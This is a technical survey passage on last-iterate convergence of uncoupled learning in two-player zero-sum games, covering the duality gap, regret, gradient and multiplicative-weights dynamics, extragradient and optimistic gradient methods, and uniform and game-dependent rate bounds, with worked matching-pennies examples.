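# Last-iterate convergence of uncoupled learning in two-player zero-sum games: methods and rate bounds

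## Zero-sum games, uncoupled learners and what counts as convergence

In a two-player zero-sum game, such as two-person poker or matching pennies, one player's loss is the other's gain. When both players know the game and it is small enough to write down, a linear program finds optimal strategies for them. Learning in games studies what happens when two players meet round after round without knowing the game, and each adjusts its strategy according to its own results. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, gave practical reasons for studying this case: the payoffs may be unknown, the game may be too large for a linear program, and the opponent may be weak enough that a learner can do better than "optimal" play.

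Two such learners can approach an equilibrium in more than one sense. The average of their strategies over time may approach equilibrium while the strategies themselves keep changing. Last-iterate convergence is the stronger property that their current strategies approach equilibrium. Convergence of the average has been standard material since the 1990s. Most known rates for the last iterate are much more recent, and they depend heavily on what the players observe. Interest has grown with self-play, which trains a program against copies of itself and has produced superhuman programs for Go and poker. Researchers also model the training of language models on human preferences as a zero-sum game, as Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) note in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*.

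### Matrix games and the duality gap

The game is given by a matrix A with entries between 0 and 1. (Some papers use the range −1 to 1, which only changes constants.) The row player picks a row i and the column player simultaneously picks a column j. The row player then loses A_ij, and the column player wins the same amount. Either player may randomise by using a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each action. If the players use mixed strategies x and y, the row player's expected loss is xᵀAy.

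A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing its own strategy alone. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value v (the minmax theorem). The row player has a strategy that keeps its expected loss at or below v against any opponent, and the column player has one that guarantees an expected gain of at least v. These two strategies form an equilibrium.

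In matching pennies each player shows heads or tails, and the row player loses 1 if the coins match and 0 if they differ. The value is 1/2, and the only equilibrium is for both players to show heads half the time. Suppose instead that the row player shows heads with probability 0.7 and the column player with probability 0.6. The coins match with probability 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54. By switching to tails every time, the row player would cut its loss to 0.4, a gain of 0.14. By switching to heads every time, the column player would raise its winnings to 0.7, a gain of 0.16. The sum of these two gains, 0.30, is the duality gap of the pair (some papers say exploitability gap). In general:

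Gap(x, y) = max_j (xᵀA)_j − min_i (Ay)_i

The current expected loss of 0.54 cancels because it enters one player's gain with a plus sign and the other's with a minus sign, which leaves 0.7 − 0.4. The gap is never negative, and it is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. If it is at most ε, neither player can gain more than ε by deviating. For matching pennies, where p and q are the two players' probabilities of heads, the gap is |p − 1/2| + |q − 1/2|.

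*On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (2026) points out that the gap of current play tends to zero if and only if the distance to the set of equilibria does, since the gap is continuous and the strategies range over a closed, bounded set. At any finite time, though, play with a small gap can still be far from equilibrium, because the gap depends on the size of the payoffs. If two players play matching pennies for 0.01 instead of 1 and always show heads, their gap is only 0.01, although they are as far from the equilibrium as they can get.

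### Regret, and why the average converges

A player's regret after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single strategy in hindsight. Let x_t and y_t be the strategies in round t. The row player's regret is

R_x = Σ x_tᵀA y_t − min_x Σ xᵀA y_t

and the column player's, with winnings in place of losses, is

R_y = max_y Σ x_tᵀA y − Σ x_tᵀA y_t.

Add the two. The sums over actual play cancel, leaving max_y Σ x_tᵀA y − min_x Σ xᵀA y_t. Now divide by T. Expected loss is linear in each player's strategy, so averaging the losses is the same as taking the loss of the average strategies, x̄ and ȳ:

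(R_x + R_y) / T = max_y x̄ᵀA y − min_x xᵀA ȳ = Gap(x̄, ȳ).

Researchers credit the result to Freund and Schapire's *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999). Since the relation is an equality, any learning rule whose regret grows more slowly than T makes the average converge to equilibrium, at a rate that follows directly from the regret bound.

Rules with slowly growing regret are easy to find. The one in Freund and Schapire's 1996 paper belongs to the family now known as multiplicative weights. The learner keeps a weight for each action, shrinks the weight after each round by a factor that depends on how much that action would have lost, and plays each action in proportion to its weight. With n actions and a parameter tuned to the number of rounds T, Freund and Schapire bound the regret per round by √(2 ln n / T) + (ln n)/T. If both players of matching pennies use this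 rule for 10,000 rounds, the gap of their average strategies is below 0.024. The regret bound holds against any opponent, including one trying to make the learner fail.

### Four notions of convergence

None of this determines where x_t and y_t themselves go. For example, two players of matching pennies could have probabilities of heads (p, q) that cycle through (0.8, 0.5), (0.5, 0.8), (0.2, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.2). The pattern is artificial, but its direction is natural. When the row player favours heads, the column player moves towards heads to match, the row player then moves to tails to escape, and so on. The gap is 0.3 in every round, while the average over a cycle is exactly the equilibrium, (0.5, 0.5).

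The literature uses four notions of convergence, which Hait, Li and colleagues (2026) set side by side in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games*. On the cycle they come out like this:

| Notion | What must tend to zero | Value on the cycle after t rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average-iterate | gap of the average strategies so far | at most 0.6/t |
| Best-iterate | smallest gap in any round so far | 0.3 |
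| Random-iterate | mean of the gaps in all rounds so far | 0.3 |
| Last-iterate | gap of the strategies in round t | 0.3 |

Last-iterate convergence implies random-iterate convergence, which implies best-iterate convergence. Random-iterate convergence also implies convergence of the average, because the gap is convex, so the gap of a mean is at most the mean of the gaps. Neither best-iterate nor average-iterate convergence implies the other. In the cycle, the average converges although no round is close to equilibrium. If two players instead play the equilibrium once and heads in every later round, their best iterate is an equilibrium but their average ends up far from one.

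Measuring regret would not reveal the cycling. In every round of the cycle, the row player's expected loss is exactly 0.5, the value of the game, and both players have zero regret at the end of each lap. Real algorithms can also fail to settle. In fictitious play, one of the oldest learning rules, each player best-responds to the average of the opponent's past play. On matching pennies, the average approaches equilibrium, but play never settles. Plain gradient methods and multiplicative weights also fail to settle.

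Whether this matters depends on how the players are used. If they learn in private and their strategies are tables of probabilities, averaging takes almost no extra work, and they can deploy the average at the end. If they learn while deployed, an opponent can exploit the strategy they are using in the current round. In the first round of each lap, the row player shows heads 80% of the time, and an opponent who noticed would win 0.8 instead of 0.5. The row player's strategy will be perfectly balanced on average three rounds later, but that would not undo the loss. Zhang (2026), in *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions*, gives this risk during learning as the main motive for last-iterate guarantees.

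Neural networks are another reason to want last-iterate convergence. A network's output is not linear in its weights, so averaging the weights of two networks does not, in general, produce the average of their strategies. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) say in *The Harder Path* that it is not clear how to compute such an average at all. One workaround, used in neural fictitious self-play, is to train a separate network to imitate the average, but this adds training and another source of error. A learning rule whose current strategy is already good doesn't need the extra network.

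### Guarantees that hold in every round

Last-iterate convergence is easy to achieve if it only requires a small gap in the last round of a fixed horizon T. Both players can run any no-regret algorithm for T − 1 rounds, then each play the average of their past strategies in round T. By the theorem about averages, the gap in round T is small, even if the strategies cycled in all the earlier rounds. Cai, Luo and colleagues use this construction to explain why they insist on an anytime guarantee, which bounds the gap at every round with no horizon fixed in advance.

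If the players restart the trick with horizons of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on, they no longer need to know when the game ends, but good play is still guaranteed only at the end of each block. According to the same paper, an earlier claim of a last-iterate rate close to 1/T relied on this kind of doubling, and a flaw in the analysis means that the rate holds only for a subset of the rounds.

An anytime bound also limits the sum of the gaps across rounds. If the gap in round t is at most 1/t, the gaps over the first million rounds add up to at most about 14, compared with 300,000 on the cycle above.

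Fiegel and colleagues distinguish a related property, which they call output convergence. It requires that an algorithm can output a good pair of strategies at every round, but the players don't have to use them. The running average of a no-regret algorithm meets this requirement, including the anytime condition. An anytime bound therefore establishes last-iterate convergence only if it applies to the strategies from which the players draw their actions.

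Convergence rates also differ in what their constants depend on. A uniform rate holds with the same constant for every payoff matrix of a given size. A game-dependent rate also holds for every matrix, but its constant may depend on, for example, the smallest probability that the equilibrium gives to any action it uses. Cai, Farina and colleagues (2025), in *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence*, note that such constants can be arbitrarily large even with two actions per player. Even a fast game-dependent rate can therefore give no useful guarantee for any number of rounds chosen before seeing the game.

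### What the players may know

If the players knew the payoff matrix, each could solve the game privately and play its optimal strategy from the first round. Convergence is therefore a meaningful question only when the players' information is limited, usually by requiring that they be uncoupled.

The term "uncoupled" comes from economics. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, called a learning process uncoupled if the way a player adjusts its strategy does not depend on the other players' payoffs. It may depend on the player's own payoffs and on everyone's current strategies. They proved that no smooth process of this kind converges stably to equilibrium in every game, even if only games with a single equilibrium are considered.

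One of their examples has three players arranged in a circle, each with two actions and each wanting to mismatch the next. At the only equilibrium, every player randomises half and half. If the third player's payoffs change slightly, the equilibrium shifts, but only in the first player's strategy. For a process to converge in the new game, the first player must stand still at the new equilibrium. Since the first player cannot see the third player's payoffs, it must also stand still at that point in the original game. The same argument applies to every such small change and, by symmetry, to the other two players, so near the equilibrium no player's motion responds to its own strategy. The matrix of the linearised dynamics therefore has zeros along its diagonal, but the kind of stability required here needs the diagonal to have a negative sum.

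This theorem does not cover two-player zero-sum games. Hart and Mas-Colell say so themselves and give the reason: in a zero-sum game, a player's own payoffs determine the opponent's. (The result also depends on the process having no memory and no randomness. In a follow-up, *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, the same economists showed that random experimentation plus recall of the last two periods is enough to reach pure equilibria where these exist.)

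In a zero-sum game, a player who knows its own payoffs knows the entire game. This exempts zero-sum games from the theorem, but it also makes the 2003 definition nearly useless for them. In 2011, Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Kim proposed a stricter condition, strong uncoupledness, in *Near-Optimal No-Regret Algorithms for Zero-Sum Games*. Neither player knows the matrix or how many actions the opponent has. Between rounds, a player may store only a constant number of past strategies and payoff vectors, or running totals of them, and may do only polynomial-time computation. The storage limit is meant to prevent players from using the early rounds to reconstruct the matrix and then solving it in private. They also rule out "funny bit arithmetic", meaning packing the whole history of play into the digits of one enormous number.

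Later papers keep this basic idea but relax its conditions. In most work on rates, "uncoupled" means that each player updates from its own actions and feedback, without knowing the game or communicating with the opponent. These papers often don't mention memory limits. The stricter term "strongly-uncoupled" is also used more loosely. Tsuchiya, in *Tight Regret Upper and Lower Bounds for Optimistic Hedge*, applies it to a setting in which players know the opponent's number of actions, and uses that knowledge to get better regret bounds. Uncoupledness is difficult to define mathematically.

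The informational set-up also specifies what feedback each player receives. Under gradient feedback, a player learns after each round the exact expected payoff of each of its actions against the opponent's current mixed strategy. For the row player this is the vector Ay, the gradient of its expected loss. If the column player of matching pennies shows heads with probability 0.6, the row player sees 0.6 for heads and 0.4 for tails. Under bandit feedback, each player draws a single action and sees only the resulting payoff. If the row player shows heads, for example, it learns only whether the coins matched, which gives it one noisy bit about heads and no information about tails.

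Under bandit feedback, noise alone prevents even average-iterate convergence from being faster than t^(-1/2), because it takes on the order of 1/ε² observations to tell an expected loss of 1/2 from one of 1/2 + ε. Last-iterate convergence is harder still because a player has to keep trying actions that look bad in case they are not. Regret can stay low if this happens rarely, but Hait and colleagues point out that last-iterate convergence requires a reasonably good strategy in every round, not just in most.

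Bandit feedback also makes the strategies themselves random, so papers must specify in what sense a rate holds. Some bound the expected gap in each round. Others prove high-probability guarantees. Zhang uses the strong form, in which the gap stays under the bound in all rounds at once with probability at least 1 − δ. An occasional round with a very large gap violates this guarantee but barely changes the expected gap.

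### From exponents to rounds

The results in this field are mostly exponents, and differences between them look smaller than they are. If the gap after t rounds is t^(-a), then reaching a gap of ε takes (1/ε)^(1/a) rounds. Ignoring constants:

| Rate | Rounds for a gap of 0.1 | Rounds for a gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/t | 10 | 100 |
| t^(-1/2) | 100 | 10^4 |
| t^(-1/4) | 10^4 | 10^8 |
| t^(-1/8) | 10^8 | 10^16 |

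With gradient feedback, the last iterate can converge at a rate of 1/t. With bandit feedback, the first high-probability rate for uncoupled players was t^(-1/8), proved in 2023. *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, April 2026) improved this to t^(-1/4), up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, at a million rounds per second this cuts the time to reach a gap of 0.01 from about 300 years to under two minutes.

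The ignored constants matter, however, because they grow with the number of actions d. Zhang extracted a bound of order d²t^(-1/4) from the proof of the t^(-1/4) result, compared with √d·t^(-1/8) for the 2023 algorithm. With ten actions per player and a target gap of 0.1, both formulas give 10^12 rounds. The t^(-1/4) bound is better only for smaller gaps. At 0.01, it gives 10^16 rounds, compared with 10^20 for the 2023 algorithm. These are upper bounds, so either algorithm may do far better in practice.

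## Gradient play and its optimistic correction

Gradient play is the obvious way to use gradient feedback. Each player shifts probability towards the better actions in proportion to their advantage. When both players do this in a zero-sum game, they tend to circle the equilibrium or drift away from it, but a small correction makes play converge. Korpelevich published one version of the correction in 1976, and in 1980 Popov published another that needs less computation, but nobody knew how fast the current strategies converge until 2020–2022.

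### Gradient play worked by hand

Suppose the row player chooses any real number x, the column player chooses any real number y, and the row player loses xy. The only equilibrium is (0, 0), because a player facing any nonzero number could always do better by moving further in one direction. The game is unconstrained, but it closely resembles matching pennies, where the players choose probabilities instead of arbitrary numbers. If they show heads with probabilities p and q, the row player's expected loss is 1/2 + 2(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2), so x and y correspond to the players' deviations from a fair coin.

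The row player's loss rises with x at rate y, and the column player's winnings rise with y at rate x. With a step size η, one round of simultaneous gradient play gives

x′ = x − ηy and y′ = y + ηx.

Square both and add. The cross terms cancel, which leaves

x′² + y′² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

The squared distance to equilibrium therefore grows by a factor of 1 + η² in every round. With η = 0.1 the increase is 1% per round, but after 1,000 rounds the players are 145 times as far from equilibrium as at the start. They circle it about once every 63 rounds, and their distance from it grows by 37% each time.

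Each step is at right angles to the line from the equilibrium to the current point, so it follows the tangent of a circle around the equilibrium and ends outside that circle. Smaller steps slow this down, but each one still multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by a factor above 1, so no sequence of step sizes brings the players closer. If the players take turns, so that the column player responds to x′ instead of x, the quantity x² + y² − ηxy stays constant and the players cycle for ever in a bounded region.

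Matching pennies behaves the same way. A gradient step may leave a player with invalid probabilities, so the player projects them onto the nearest valid mixed strategy. With two actions, the projected update for p − 1/2 and q − 1/2 is the same as the update for x and y above until a probability reaches 0 or 1. If the players start at (0.8, 0.5) with η = 0.1, a probability first reaches 0 or 1 after a little over 100 rounds.

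### Multiplicative weights does not escape the problem

In matching pennies, multiplicative weights follows nearly the same rotation as gradient play, in different coordinates, even though it never lets a probability reach zero. Let p and q be the players' probabilities of heads, and let u = ln(p/(1 − p)) and v = ln(q/(1 − q)) be the corresponding log-odds. One round gives u′ = u − η(2q − 1) and v′ = v + η(2p − 1). When p and q are near 1/2, 2q − 1 is about v/2 and 2p − 1 is about u/2, so each round multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium in these coordinates by about 1 + η²/4.

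The argument extends to any matrix game with an interior equilibrium, meaning one that gives every action a positive probability. Measure the row player's distance from its equilibrium strategy x* by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(x*, x) = Σ x*_i ln(x*_i / x_i), which is zero when the two agree. A round of multiplicative weights changes this divergence by

η x*ᵀAy + ln Σ x_i exp(−η(Ay)_i).

By convexity, the logarithm is at least −η xᵀAy, with equality only if all the row player's actions are equally good. The column player's divergence satisfies a similar inequality. Adding the two inequalities cancels the xᵀAy terms, so the total change is at least η(x*ᵀAy − xᵀAy*). At an interior equilibrium, every strategy does equally well against the opponent's equilibrium strategy, so both terms equal the value of the game and their difference is zero. The total divergence therefore rises in every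 round in which the players are not at equilibrium.

In 2018, Bailey and Piliouras proved the broader result that players who use follow-the-regularised-leader rules in zero-sum matrix games diverge from interior equilibria. Golowich, Pattathil and Daskalakis (2020) summarise this result in *Tight last-iterate convergence rates for no-regret learning in multi-player games*. Under these rules, a player picks the strategy that minimises its total past loss plus a regulariser, a convex function that stops the player from jumping straight to whichever action has been best so far. Negative entropy as the regulariser gives multiplicative weights, and squared length gives a form of gradient play.

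The outward drift comes from the length of the steps. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies the limit of infinitely short steps, where follow-the-regularised-leader runs in continuous time. If the game has an interior equilibrium, almost every trajectory returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often. This holds for a broad class of regularisers, even if the two players use different ones.

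The proof tracks accumulated payoff differences between actions, which determine the players' strategies. In this space the dynamics preserve volume, so a set of starting points with positive volume cannot shrink to a single point. The dynamics also conserve a measure of the players' joint distance from equilibrium, which is x² + y² for the payoff xy and the total Kullback–Leibler divergence for multiplicative weights. This keeps trajectories bounded and, together with volume preservation, implies that almost every trajectory repeatedly returns close to its starting point.

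If there is no interior equilibrium, the players gradually abandon the actions that no equilibrium uses and then cycle among the rest. They can converge only if the game has a single equilibrium in which neither player randomises. Even so, their average regret falls like 1/t against any opponent, compared with 1/√t for the same rules in discrete rounds.

### Extragradient and optimistic gradient

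The trouble with gradient play is that each player responds to where the opponent was. Suppose that each could respond to where the opponent is about to be:

x′ = x − ηy′ and y′ = y + ηx′.

Solving these equations shows that the squared distance is now multiplied by 1/(1 + η²) at each step. This update is the proximal point method. Players cannot use it directly, because each would need to know the other's next move before making its own, but they can approximate it.

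For the general case, write z = (x, y) for both strategies together and F(z) = (Ay, −Aᵀx) for the gradients of both players' losses. Let Π denote projection onto the permitted strategies. Gradient play is then z′ = Π[z − ηF(z)]. Korpelevich's extragradient method makes a trial step, looks at the gradient there, and then uses that gradient to take the real step from the original point:

1. z_{k+½} = Π[z_k − ηF(z_k)]
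2. z_{k+1} = Π[z_k − ηF(z_{k+½})]

In the game xy, the trial point is (x − ηy, y + ηx). Stepping from (x, y) with the gradient at the trial point gives

x′ = (1 − η²)x − ηy and y′ = (1 − η²)y + ηx.

Each step multiplies the squared distance by (1 − η²)² + η² = 1 − η² + η⁴. With η = 0.1 this factor is 0.9901, almost the same as for the proximal point method. After 1,000 steps the distance is 0.7% of its initial value, whereas gradient play would have multiplied it by 145.

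However, extragradient needs two gradients per step. In a repeated game the players only see gradients at the strategies they play, so they would have to spend every other round on trial strategies. Golowich and colleagues point out that such a player's regret can grow in proportion to T. For example, suppose heads has loss 1 and tails has loss 0 in the rounds when the player plays z_k, and both have loss 0 in the trial rounds. Only gradients from trial rounds have a lasting effect on the player's strategy, and these are all zero. A player who starts with a fair coin therefore keeps playing it and has an expected loss of 1/2 in every second round, while always playing tails would have given no loss.

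Popov's method, now usually called optimistic gradient, replaces the gradient for the trial step with one that the player already has. Each player keeps a base strategy z_k and plays a separate strategy w_k. A round goes as follows:

1. Take the gradient from the last round and play w_{k+1} = Π[z_k − ηF(w_k)].
2. Observe the new gradient F(w_{k+1}).
3. Update the base strategy to z_{k+1} = Π[z_k − ηF(w_{k+1})].

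This requires one observation per round, made at the strategy actually played. Each player needs only its own half of F, so the method is uncoupled. The name comes from the assumption behind the first step, that the next gradient will resemble the last one. Without constraints, the two updates combine into a single formula for the strategies played:

w_{k+1} = w_k − 2ηF(w_k) + ηF(w_{k−1}).

The player takes an ordinary gradient step and adds a correction for how the gradient has just changed. If the opponent has been moving towards heads, the player acts as if that movement will continue. In the game xy, the squared distance to equilibrium is soon multiplied by (1 + √(1 − 4η²))/2 each round. For η = 0.1 this factor is 0.9899, which is slightly better than extragradient's and requires half as many observations. In matching pennies starting from (0.8, 0.5), the duality gap falls from 0.3 to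 0.01 in about 700 rounds.

Optimistic gradient also protects a player whose opponent doesn't use it. With step sizes that decrease like 1/√t, the player's regret is of order √T against any opponent, which is essentially the best possible.

### Why a rate was harder to prove than convergence

The theory covers much more than matrix games. It requires only that the operator F is monotone, which means that

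⟨F(z) − F(z′), z − z′⟩ ≥ 0

for any two points z and z′, where the brackets denote the inner product. If F is the gradient of a single function, this is the same as saying that the function is convex. In a matrix game the expression is always exactly zero, because the row player's contribution cancels the column player's. Matrix games are therefore a borderline case: F makes the players rotate but does not pull them inwards. The theory also assumes that F is L-Lipschitz, so that F(z) changes by at most L times the distance that z moves. In a matrix game, L is the largest singular value of A, which is at most d if each player has d actions and the payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

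For extragradient with a step size below 1/L, the distance to any equilibrium z* never increases. More precisely,

‖z_{k+1} − z*‖² ≤ ‖z_k − z*‖² − (1 − η²L²) ‖z_k − z_{k+½}‖².

The squared distance falls at each iteration by at least a fixed fraction of the squared length of the trial step. It cannot fall below zero, so the squared lengths have a finite sum and the trial steps tend to zero. A trial step has length zero only at an equilibrium, so the iterates converge.

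This inequality also gives a rate, but only for the best iterate. If the squared lengths of T trial steps have a bounded sum, the smallest square is at most of order 1/T, so the shortest step has length at most of order 1/√T. That step could have come long before round T, and play could have become worse since. A rate for the last iterate requires a quantity that measures the quality of the current strategies and never rises.

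The duality gap itself does not always decrease as the players approach the equilibrium. In matching pennies from (0.8, 0.5), extragradient with η = 0.1 moves the players closer to the equilibrium at every step, but the gap rises from 0.30 to 0.41 over the first eight steps. The gap in this game is |p − 1/2| + |q − 1/2|, so at a given distance from the equilibrium it is larger when both players deviate from 1/2 than when only one does.

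Without constraints, the length of F(z) does qualify, and the proof for extragradient takes only a few lines. Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng (2022) give it in *Tight Last-Iterate Convergence of the Extragradient and the Optimistic Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm*. Write F₀, F₁ and F₂ for the gradients at the current point, the trial point and the next point. The real step is −ηF₁, so monotonicity between the current and next points gives

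⟨F₂ − F₀, F₁⟩ ≤ 0.

The trial point and the next point differ by η(F₁ − F₀). Since ηL is below 1, the Lipschitz condition gives

‖F₁ − F₂‖² ≤ ‖F₁ − F₀‖².

Expanding the squares and rearranging gives ‖F₂‖² ≤ ‖F₀‖² + 2⟨F₁, F₂ − F₀⟩. The last term is at most zero by the monotonicity inequality, so ‖F₂‖ ≤ ‖F₀‖. The gradient norm never increases, so the best-iterate rate also holds for the last iterate.

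This argument fails when the strategies are constrained. At the equilibrium of matching pennies, each action gives the row player an expected loss of 1/2, so the gradient is (1/2, 1/2), not zero. The row player still can't reduce the loss, because raising one probability lowers the other by the same amount. Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng therefore replaced the length of F with what they call the tangent residual, the length of the part of −F that the constraints do not block. The tangent residual never increases under extragradient. They could not show this for optimistic gradient, but they found that the squared tangent residual at z_k plus the correction term ‖F(z_k) − F(w_k)‖² never increases.

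A computer search using sum-of-squares programming found both the correction term and the proofs. This technique proves that an expression can't be negative by searching for a way to write it as a sum of squares with the help of the known inequalities. The original certificate for extragradient was an identity between polynomials of degree 8 in 27 variables, and it was later simplified considerably.

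### The uniform 1/√T bounds

The first last-iterate rates were for unconstrained problems. Golowich, Pattathil and colleagues (2020), in *Last Iterate is Slower than Averaged Iterate*, proved that extragradient's gap after T steps is of order 1/√T. Later that year, Golowich, Pattathil and Daskalakis proved the same rate for optimistic gradient.

In the unconstrained game xy, a player can gain an unlimited amount by deviating whenever the opponent is not exactly at zero. These papers therefore compute the gap using only deviations within a bounded region, typically a ball whose radius is comparable to the initial distance from equilibrium.

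Both proofs also assumed that the derivative of F is itself Lipschitz. Gorbunov and co-authors showed in 2021 that extragradient does not need this assumption, contrary to the view in the extragradient paper. The assumption always holds for matrix games, because F is linear and its derivative is constant. The constraints on mixed strategies were the more serious limitation for these games.

Two groups closed that gap in 2022. Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng proved the 1/√T rate for both methods on any closed convex set, including the simplex of mixed strategies. Gorbunov, Taylor and Gidel independently proved the same rate for optimistic gradient, with and without constraints, in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Gradient Method for Monotone Variational Inequalities*.

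Gorbunov and colleagues also used a computer to find a result to prove. For each horizon N, they considered the worst possible operator, dimension and sequence of points, and relaxed this search into a semidefinite program, which standard solvers can handle. The resulting bound on the squared gradient fell like 1/N, but they had solved the programs for only a few values of N, so this suggested the rate without proving it. They then proved that in the unconstrained case, with a step size of 1/(3L) and an initial distance D from equilibrium, the squared length of the gradient after N steps is at most 123L²D²/(N + 32).

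Both groups' bounds are uniform, in that their constants depend on the payoff matrix only through L and the distance from the starting point to an equilibrium. In a matrix game, the number of actions limits L and the size of the simplex limits the distance. The bounds also hold at every round for the strategies the players actually use. However, the constants can be large. For matching pennies from (0.8, 0.5) with η = 0.1, Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng's bound on the gap of optimistic gradient is about 51/√T. This guarantees a gap of 0.01 after about 26 million rounds, but optimistic gradient actually reaches that gap in about 700.

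### Lower bounds and the simplex

The 1/√T rate is often loose for a single game, but it is tight across all games. Golowich, Pattathil and colleagues proved a matching lower bound: for every T there is an unconstrained bilinear game in which the gap of extragradient after T steps is at least LD²/(2√(20T)). The average of extragradient's iterates converges at a rate of 1/T, so in the worst case the last iterate needs roughly the square of the number of steps that the average needs to reach the same gap.

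The hard games are several copies of xy with the payoffs multiplied by a small number ν. A smaller ν means smaller gradients, so the squared distance to equilibrium shrinks only by a factor of about 1 − η²ν² per step. If ν = 1/(η√T), this factor is 1 − 1/T, and after T steps the players have covered less than half of the distance. The gap is then of the order of ν, or 1/(η√T). If ν were larger, the players would have converged by then, and if it were smaller, the gap would be small regardless of what they did.

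The lower bound would be false if the class of algorithms included averaging, so the extragradient paper considers stationary methods, which use only the current point and apply the same linear update at every step. It also shows that decreasing step sizes would not help extragradient. Golowich, Pattathil and Daskalakis extended the lower bound to stationary methods that use the last p points and their gradients, which include optimistic gradient with p = 2.

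Their extension is weaker in that its constant depends on the algorithm. No single stationary method can beat 1/√T as T grows, but the theorem does not rule out doing better by choosing a different method for each horizon. They could prove only a lower bound of order 1/T with a constant independent of the algorithm.

Neither lower bound applies directly to matrix games, because both papers work with unconstrained games. Golowich, Pattathil and Daskalakis explicitly leave constraints to future work. Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng rely on these same lower bounds when they call their rate tight for arbitrary convex sets. The whole space is one such set, so the rate is tight for the class, but this does not establish whether it is tight on the simplex.

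Matching pennies is enough to show that it is for projected extragradient and optimistic gradient with a fixed step size. The projected updates are the same as in the unconstrained game as long as no probability reaches 0 or 1, and none does, because both methods move inwards from (0.8, 0.5). The hard unconstrained game is therefore matching pennies with stakes of ν. The table shows ν times the distance to equilibrium (in p and q) for optimistic gradient with η = 0.1. The duality gap is between 1 and 1.41 times this number.

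| Stakes ν | After 100 rounds | After 10,000 rounds | After 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 3 × 10⁻²³ | practically 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 6 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| 0.01 | 0.0030 | 0.0030 | 0.0018 |
| 0.001 | 0.00030 | 0.00030 | 0.00030 |

The largest entries in the three columns are 0.18, 0.018 and 0.0018. With 100 times as many rounds, the worst case improves only tenfold, which is the 1/√T rate. Players who knew that the stakes were low could take larger steps, but they do not know the game, and a step size that is safe for stakes of 1 is very slow for stakes of 0.01. (If the players start from uniform strategies, which are already an equilibrium of matching pennies, a two-action game with its equilibrium elsewhere works just as well.)

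This calculation covers only these two methods. The general theorems about stationary methods rely on linear updates, but projection onto the simplex is not linear once a strategy reaches the boundary.

### Linear rates that depend on the game

The rows of the table show a very different pattern, because the gap eventually falls exponentially for any fixed stakes. Optimisation researchers call this linear convergence because the logarithm of the error falls along a straight line.

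Wei, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Last-iterate Convergence in Constrained Saddle-point Optimization*, proved that projected optimistic gradient converges linearly in every matrix game. Earlier results for matrix games had needed a unique equilibrium, and some required exponentially small step sizes. Wei and colleagues need neither. For any step size up to 1/(8L), the squared distance to the set of equilibria after t rounds is at most

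64 (1 + c)^(−t)

times its initial value, where c is the smaller of 16η²C²/81 and 1/2.

The constant C depends on the game and measures how strong the players' incentives to deviate are when they are away from equilibrium. At any pair of strategies at distance r from the nearest equilibrium, the players have some deviation whose combined gain, per unit of distance moved, is at least Cr. A large C gives at least one player a clear reason to move even near equilibrium, while a C close to zero means the players can be far from equilibrium and almost indifferent.

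The proof uses C to rule out short steps far from equilibrium. As with extragradient, the squared distance (plus a small correction term) falls in each round by at least a fixed fraction of the squared length of the players' moves. Since the incentive to move is at least Cr, the moves are at least of order ηCr. Each round therefore reduces the squared distance by a fixed fraction of order η²C². In matching pennies with stakes ν, C is proportional to ν, which agrees with the factor of 1 − η²ν² above.

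This result depends on the simplex having flat faces. Wei and colleagues show that a positive C exists for every bilinear game on a polytope, a bounded region with flat faces. They also construct a bilinear game on a region with a curved boundary where the squared distance falls no faster than 1/t², so convergence is not linear.

The linear rate does not conflict with the 1/√T lower bound, because it holds for a fixed game as the number of rounds grows (a row of the table), while the lower bound concerns the worst game for a fixed number of rounds (a column). By the time optimistic gradient has converged in the game with stakes of 0.1, the worst case is the game with stakes of 0.01. No positive value of C works for all games, so the linear rates for individual games do not give a uniform linear rate.

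The linear bound guarantees progress only after about 1/c rounds, which Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng note may be exponentially large in the dimension of the problem. Until then, their 1/√T bound is stronger.

Convergence may be much faster in typical games than in the worst case. Wei and colleagues ran optimistic gradient on a game with 32 actions per player and random payoffs, and for every step size that did not cause divergence, the logarithm of the error eventually decreased linearly. Optimistic multiplicative weights, which applies the same correction to multiplicative weights, also converged linearly in this experiment, but generally more slowly. They found this somewhat surprising, since multiplicative weights is usually preferred on the simplex when the aim is low regret.

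## Optimistic multiplicative weights: convergence with no uniform rate

Optimistic multiplicative weights has an advantage over optimistic gradient in that its regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of actions. Its current strategies also converge to equilibrium in every matrix game, but no single bound on the convergence time can hold for all games, even when each player has only two actions.

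### The update and its average

Let ℓ_s(i) be the expected loss of action i in round s. In round t, each player chooses action i with probability proportional to

exp(−η [ℓ_1(i) + … + ℓ_{t−1}(i) + ℓ_{t−1}(i)]).

Without the last term, this is ordinary multiplicative weights. *On the convergence of learning dynamics in games* (Grand-Clément, 2024) says the optimistic version "counts the last loss twice". The extra copy is a guess at the next loss, and the true loss replaces it one round later.

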